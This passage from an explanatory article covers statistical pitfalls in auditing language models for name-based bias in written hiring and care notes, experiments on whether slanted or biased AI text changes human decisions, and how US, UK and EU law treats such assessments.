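| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in patients on the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Yang and Wang found that the least accurate labeller gave the estimate closest to the truth. They then had eight models score children's essays from a real trial of a literacy programme. The effect was 0.44 with human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model that agreed best with the human scores on individual essays did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

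To correct for such errors, the auditor needs people to check a random sample of labels from each group. The Rogan–Gladen correction then estimates the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Dividing each name's measured rate by the labeller's catch rate for that name brings both Mark's 54% (0.54 ÷ 0.9) and Claire's 48% (0.48 ÷ 0.8) back to 60%. But the catch rates are estimates, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty they add. If people check 100 true mentions for each name, that uncertainty alone gives the corrected gap a margin of error of about seven points, which is more than the six-point gap the labeller created.

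Even a small set of human labels can therefore be valuable. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses. The best models' labels led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, most often when the p-value was near 0.05. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate, but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. The models are now old, but an auditor still has to check a newer model's labels on each group's texts.

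### Comparing only candidates with equal scores

To study text separately from scores, an auditor might keep only the pairs in which Mark and Claire got the same score. This selection can distort the comparison because the name may have affected the score.

Suppose a model mentions the budget in half of its notes, whichever name is on the résumé. It always gives Mark a 7, but gives Claire a 7 only if her note mentions the budget and a 6 if it doesn't. About 50 of every 100 pairs will have equal scores, and in those pairs Claire's note always mentions the budget, while Mark's mentions it half the time. The model holds women to a higher standard, but an auditor who compared only these pairs would conclude that it emphasises women's budgets. Even if the model mentioned the budget in only 30% of Claire's notes, the equal-score pairs would still show 100% for her and 50% for him.

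The remedy is to analyse every pair and report the scores alongside the text. Another option is to state the decision in the prompt and ask the model only to explain it, as Veldanda did. Every explanation then concerns the same decision, so the auditor doesn't have to discard any pairs. But this tests how a model justifies a decision it was given. A model that would never have rejected Mark has to find reasons for rejecting him, and these may not resemble what it would write in practice.

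Equal scores may not even mean that the model rated two candidates equally. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changing only the author's name and university. The models gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10. For seven of the models, the researchers also used the probability of each possible rating to calculate an average:

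soft rating = sum of (each rating × its probability)

If a model gives a 70% probability to 6 and 30% to 7, the soft rating is 6.3. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, it is 6.45. A model that picks the most probable number will write 6 both times.

For accepted papers, Ministral 8B, a small model, gave the same whole-number rating to strong and weak universities in 94.2% of comparisons. Its soft ratings favoured the strong university in 68.6% of comparisons and the weak one in 26.6%. Differences between men and women were smaller, and their direction depended on the model.

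Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training may have hidden the models' preferences, but rounding alone can explain why small preferences disappear from whole-number scores. The percentages also don't show how large the preferences were, since a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 1. An auditor who can't see the probabilities could ask for scores out of 100, though a model may still use only round numbers.

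### Counting repeated outputs as separate people

A thousand pairs of notes about 20 résumés contain much less information than a thousand pairs about 1,000 résumés. If the name matters more for some résumés than others, repeated notes on one résumé will tend to show similar gaps. The effective number of pairs is:

effective number = total pairs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

m is the number of pairs per résumé, and ρ is the correlation between gaps from the same résumé. With 50 pairs for each of 20 résumés, a correlation of only 0.025 makes the 1,000 pairs as informative as about 450 independent pairs.

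Suppose 1,000 pairs of assessments come from 20 résumés, the average gap in mentions of the budget is five points, and in half the pairs only one assessment mentions it. An auditor who treats all the pairs as independent gets a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. The simplest remedy is to average the gap for each résumé and then analyse the 20 averages. If these have a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval is −2 to 12 points, and the gap could be due to chance. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers about two billion data points, averages in this way before any test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) instead uses a bootstrap that resamples whole patient cases.

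Responses that share a name should also be treated as a cluster. Howell and colleagues collected 80,500 responses to each prompt, but used only 40 names, four universities and ten papers. They calculated their margins of error by treating each name as a cluster, which is appropriate for comparisons of sex and race. Their results on prestige still depend on two prestigious universities, Harvard and Stanford, and two less prestigious ones, and repeating the prompts can't show whether other universities would give the same result. With a budget for 1,000 notes, five notes on each of 200 résumés are usually better than 50 on each of 20.

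### No significant difference is not equality

A test can find no significant difference because the groups are equal or because the study is too small. In the earlier example, the notes disagreed about the budget in 34 of 100 pairs. With that much disagreement, a study of 100 pairs would detect a true gap of five points only about 14% of the time. This probability is the study's power. The number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately:

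pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of pairs that disagree ÷ gap²

For a gap of five points, this gives 7.84 × 0.34 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,070 pairs. If the auditor tests twelve facts and divides the 5% threshold by twelve, 1.96 becomes 2.87 and the number of pairs rises to about 1,900.

To show that two groups are practically equal, the auditor needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end.) Suppose the margin is five points and the measured gap is one point. With 100 pairs, the interval runs from about −9 to 11, so the auditor can't rule out a gap of more than five points in either direction. With 1,000 pairs, it runs from −2 to 4, and the auditor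 can conclude that any gap is smaller than five points.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin of an equivalence test. In the hiring ratings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected, Black applicants had a slight advantage that was just significant before correction. They had set the margin at 0.090 points, which was the advantage Lukk had reported, and the upper bound of their equivalence test was 0.084. Their data therefore suggest that Black applicants may have an advantage, but a smaller one than Lukk reported.

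Their margin was appropriate for checking an earlier result, but it doesn't establish how large a gap is acceptable in hiring. That depends on the decision, because a one-point gap may be trivial when everyone gets an interview but important when only one place is left.

### A reporting checklist

An audit of written assessments should report:

1. The number of résumés, names and reruns separately, and how the analysis grouped them.
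2. The signed gap and confidence interval for every fact tested, including those that showed no difference.
3. How much the notes changed on reruns and when the name changed within a group.
4. How many tests the auditor ran, which ones were planned in advance and which correction was applied.
5. Which notes the auditor used to choose the measures and which to test them.
6. The labeller's catch rate and false-alarm rate for each group, and how many labels people checked.
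7. Any pairs left out, with the reason.
8. The smallest gap that would matter, chosen in advance, whether the method detects a planted gap of that size, and whether the results rule it out.

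## Whether slanted text changes decisions, and how the law treats it

A slanted note affects someone's prospects only if a reader acts on it. Nghiem and colleagues tested this step with models as hiring managers, and no care manager read the summaries of social care records. Most experiments on human readers have tested blunt criticism or a recommendation rather than emphasis.

### Professors reading letters

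In their 2009 study of recommendation letters, Madera and colleagues also had six psychology professors rate how hireable each applicant seemed, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each professor read 25 letters that all six read and 100 that none of the others read. The researchers had removed the names and replaced "he" and "she" with "he/she", so any effect of the applicant's sex had to come through the text.

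Letters one standard deviation above average in communal language got ratings about 0.28 standard deviations lower, while agentic language had no significant effect. Because letters about women were more communal, the researchers concluded that this language put women at a disadvantage in the ratings. But the effect of gender through communal language is small (0.28 × 0.26 = 0.07 in standardised units), and the professors did not rate women significantly lower overall.

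Nobody altered these letters, so the communal language may not be what influenced the professors. A referee with little research to praise might write about kindness instead, and the professors may have noticed the missing research. The measure also counted words about other people, which are weak evidence of warmth.

An experiment avoids this problem by changing one sentence and keeping the rest of the letter the same. In *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018) sent 305 American professors a one-page letter recommending an applicant for a research post. The letters differed only in the applicant's sex and in one sentence, which had five versions. The professors then rated the applicant's research ability from 1 to 7.

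| Version of the sentence | Gist | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Will be a solid independent researcher | 3.78 |
| Irrelevant | Is an avid skier and enjoys photography | 3.96 |
| Faint praise | Will become better than average | 3.52 |
| Hedge | The writer is uncertain about top potential, but the applicant could be solid | 3.43 |
| Negative | Lacks the skills to be the best researcher | 2.89 |

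The negative sentence lowered the rating by 0.89 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a lot for one sentence in a favourable letter. Madera and colleagues report that the hedge also lowered ratings significantly, but their published averages and group sizes don't support this. A difference of 0.35 between groups of 49 and 57 people gives a t of only about 1.6. The group sizes they list also add up to 281, not 305. Faint praise and the irrelevant detail had no clear effect. None of the sentences changed ratings of teaching, so readers applied the criticism only to the skill it concerned.

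The applicant's sex made no significant difference, alone or in combination with the sentence. The researchers therefore argue that doubt raisers harm women more only because referees use them more often about women. The average harm may still be modest. In Trix and Psenka's sample, the share of letters with doubt raisers was 12 percentage points higher for women. If every doubt raiser lowered a rating by 0.89 points, as the negative sentence did, that difference would lower women's average rating by about 0.1 points (0.12 × 0.89), though an applicant whose letter contained one would lose the full 0.89.

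The negative sentence also contains a judgement that the control sentence lacks, so the experiment is good evidence that readers respond to open criticism in a letter, but weak evidence that they respond to a change of emphasis. The subtler sentences, which were closer to a change of emphasis, had less effect.

In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, six recruitment experts compared summaries that differed in emphasis. Four preferred summaries that included figures, and one preferred summaries without them. Three slightly preferred an emphasis on the candidate's own impact over the team's, while a fourth strongly preferred an emphasis on the team's. The same slant could therefore help a candidate with one recruiter and hurt them with another. However, the experts were choosing between two summaries of the same person, not deciding whom to interview.

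### People who follow a biased recommendation

The effects of a recommendation are much larger. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for jobs such as construction manager and housekeeper. Each scenario showed five men: two White candidates, two candidates from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one clearly unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could record which group got the extra place.

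Without AI advice, White candidates got the extra place for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. Participants also followed milder biases closely. When the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, those candidates got the extra place 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only the others.

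The design probably produced close to the largest possible effect. The four qualified candidates were deliberately similar, so a participant with no preference had little reason to ignore the advice. The participants came from an online panel, and few had much hiring experience. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform, where recruiters searched a database by hand, relied on AI matching or combined the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer outcomes. A recruiter who searches for candidates may be harder to sway than someone given four minutes and a list that already has recommendations on it.

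### Advice that describes

A note that doesn't tell the reader what to do may have less influence. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency. For each one, they had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly assigned the man's race and religion in each summary.

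Some participants got no advice. Others got advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Some of those who got advice saw a recommendation to call the police or send medical help, while the rest only saw certain calls flagged for a risk of violence. The table shows the odds of calling the police for a Black man compared with a White man, and for a Muslim man compared with one whose religion the summary didn't mention. An asterisk marks significant results.

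| Participants | Comparison | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Black to White | 0.84 | 1.54\* | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim to not stated | 0.85 | 1.49\* | 0.79 |
| Others | Black to White | 1.10 | 1.55\* | 1.02 |
| Others | Muslim to not stated | 0.73 | 1.72\* | 0.83 |

If participants called the police for half of the White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they did so for 61% of the Black men. The biased recommendations created a gap that was absent without them, and clinical training did little to prevent it.

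Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their unbiased judgement, but the evidence is stronger for religion than for race. The confidence interval for clinicians who saw flags about Black men runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the effect of the recommendation. The difference between the two kinds of advice is significant for religion in both groups of participants, but not for race in either. A better argument for flags is that people followed them less than recommendations. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a biased flag had no detectable effect.

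Slanted notes may do harm even if they only describe. Clinicians followed flags from an unbiased model, so descriptions can influence them. Each flag also adds one piece of information to a call summary that the participant can read in full, whereas a recruiter who reads only a model's note can't see the budget it left out. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues that descriptive systems don't provide neutral information either, because they can favour certain goals and values. Choosing which four of twelve facts to mention is an example.

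### The same prediction in different words

An experiment has to keep the recommendation fixed and change the text around it to isolate the effect of wording. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants saw a table of facts about a person and guessed whether that person had passed a course or earned above a certain income. All saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter got no explanation, and the rest got one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers used only cases where the model had made the same prediction in every style.

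The explanations did not change how often people were right. They made people follow the AI more often, whether its prediction was right or wrong, but the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how often people followed it. This effect is small compared with those of the biased recommendations, and participants in this task could see all the facts. The experiment also didn't compare groups of people, so it can't show whether differently worded explanations would disadvantage one group.

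Other research assumes an effect on readers without measuring it. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries by four older models differed in sentiment from the original news interview or product review in 21.86% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and very few turned praise into criticism or the reverse. The researchers assumed, based on earlier psychology research, that such changes affect decisions.

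No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had people make decisions from real model-written texts that differ only in emphasis. It would not be hard to design. A model writes notes on the same résumé under Mark's name and under Claire's, and the researchers keep pairs with the same facts available and the same score. They then cross the note with the name that the recruiter sees:

| | Recruiter sees "Mark" | Recruiter sees "Claire" |
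|---|---|---|
| Note the model wrote for Mark | Original | Swapped |
| Note the model wrote for Claire | Swapped | Original |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the note, and comparing the columns shows the recruiter's own response to the name. Detecting a fall in interview offers from 50% to 45% with 80% power would take about 1,560 independent decisions for each type of note, so the experiment would need many recruiters.

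### Written comments as evidence of stereotyping

American courts have long treated written assessments as evidence of discrimination. The leading case is *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins was a senior manager at an accounting firm. Her office proposed her for partnership, and partners across the firm sent in written comments. Many praised her work, and some objected to how she treated staff. But one partner called her "macho", another suggested she "overcompensated for being a woman", and a third advised "a course at charm school". The firm put her candidacy on hold. The partner who explained the decision advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely.

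The Supreme Court accepted that such remarks can be evidence that sex played a part in a decision, but they don't prove it by themselves, so Hopkins still had to show that the firm had relied on her sex. The Court also let an employer avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress changed this in 1991. An employer now breaks the law if sex was a motivating factor, and proving that it would have made the same decision only limits what the employee can win.

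Unlike the comments about Hopkins, which openly mentioned her sex, a note that opens with Claire's employment gap doesn't mention sex, so Claire's lawyer would also need Mark's note for comparison.

### Comparing reasons across people

Courts have developed this kind of comparison furthest in jury selection. A lawyer accused of removing jurors because of race must give another reason, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. As in the experiment with mock prosecutors, the reason nearly always sounds acceptable by itself.

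In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), Texas prosecutors had removed 10 of the 11 eligible Black members of a jury pool. They claimed they removed one of them because of his views on rehabilitation, but they had accepted White jurors with similar views. The Supreme Court held that if a reason for removing a Black juror applies just as well to a similar juror of another race who was allowed to serve, this is evidence of discrimination. The two jurors don't have to be identical, because that requirement would make such cases almost impossible to win.

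Before asking for views on the death penalty, the prosecutors also gave a graphic account of an execution to 53% of the Black members of the pool and 6% of the White ones. The Court counted this difference in framing as further evidence.

*Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) shows how unequal questioning can produce reasons to reject one group. At Curtis Flowers's sixth trial for the same murders, the prosecutor asked the five Black prospective jurors he removed a total of 145 questions, and asked the 11 White jurors who were seated a total of 12. Asking one group far more questions will turn up more objections to it, and every objection may be true. The Supreme Court treated the difference in questioning as evidence of discrimination and overturned the conviction. A model that mentions employment gaps mainly for women creates a similar record, in which women appear to have more weaknesses because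 the model reported more of theirs.

A name swap gives a closer comparison than any court has had with real jurors, because the two records differ only in the name. But it tests the tool, not the decision in dispute. A rejected applicant would have to show that the employer used the same model and prompt, and that the difference between the two assessments is larger than the variation from rerunning the same record. She would also have to connect that difference to her rejection.

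### Whether a slanted note is a harm

In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee claiming job discrimination under Title VII must show some harm to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but that the harm need not be significant. A police sergeant claimed that her department had transferred her because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular schedule, a take-home car and more prestigious work. The lower courts had dismissed her claim because they found the harm was not significant.

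Suppose Mark and Claire both score a seven and both get interviews. The employer could argue that Claire has lost nothing, and that she must still show some harm, although *Muldrow* reduced how much. Claire could answer that Title VII also forbids classifying applicants in ways that would "tend to deprive" them of opportunities, and that a worse note may count against her at the next stage. The employer has the better argument as long as the note has no further consequences, because a court would probably want to know what Claire was denied.

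If there is only one interview and the recruiter gives it to Mark, the rejection clearly harms Claire, and the note is evidence of why she was rejected. The equal scores help her case because the employer can't justify the choice by pointing to a higher score for Mark. A slanted performance review could matter in the same way if it led to an employee getting a worse assignment, even at the same pay.

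Intent is a harder problem. A recruiter who reads both notes in good faith may not know that the candidates' names changed how the model described them. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about discrimination against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor influences someone else's decision, but only if the supervisor intended the harm. It is unclear how courts would apply that requirement to a language model. An employer who keeps using a tool after an audit reveals the difference would find it harder to plead ignorance.

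British law may be better suited to name-swap tests. Under the Equality Act 2010, the test is whether somebody treats a person less favourably than they treat "or would treat" others, so a woman's treatment can be compared with that of a hypothetical man in the same circumstances. A woman whose care summary left out her poor mobility would still have to show that the omission was less favourable treatment.

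### Audits that compare scores

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring tools for bias every year. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the overall median. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, the ratio of their scoring rates is 1, the best possible result. It would still be 1 if every woman's note opened with a weakness and every man's with a strength.

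The law may not cover a tool that writes notes without scores. It covers tools that issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace a person's decision. A phrase such as "strong fit" might count as a classification, but a list of selected facts probably wouldn't.

The city could apply the same arithmetic to text. In the earlier invented example, 62% of Mark's notes mentioned the budget and 48% of Claire's did, a ratio of 48 ÷ 62 = 0.77. The auditor would need to calculate a separate ratio for each fact and test the tool by swapping names on the same record, because real applicants' records differ.

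### Broader duties and the Workday case

Other laws cover more tools but don't prescribe a test for text. The EU's AI Act classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, which brings conformity assessments and continued monitoring, as Gao and colleagues note. The Act also requires providers to examine their data for possible biases and to design systems that people can oversee. It exempts some tools that only prepare material for a human assessment, but not if they profile people, as a tool that summarises how well an applicant fits a job probably does.

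The Act originally required these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, with a latest start date of December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, came closest to covering emphasis. It applied to AI that generates "any content" used as a basis for an important decision about a person, and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In 2025, the legislature delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Employers should check the current text of each law before relying on these dates, because lawmakers have kept reopening both timetables.

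The Workday lawsuit could make the sellers of such tools liable as well as the employers who use them. Derek Mobley sued the company, which sells screening software, after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a judge ruled that the company must face class-action claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling didn't decide whether the claims are true. They concern who got through the screening, so even a win for the applicants might not settle how the law treats a slanted summary.

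California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so they may not apply to a note that a recruiter reads and weighs. The state's civil rights rules on employment, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that only help a person decide. They make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant in court. They also require employers to keep for four years the data that such systems use and produce, so a rejected applicant's lawyer could ask for the notes on everyone who applied and compare them.
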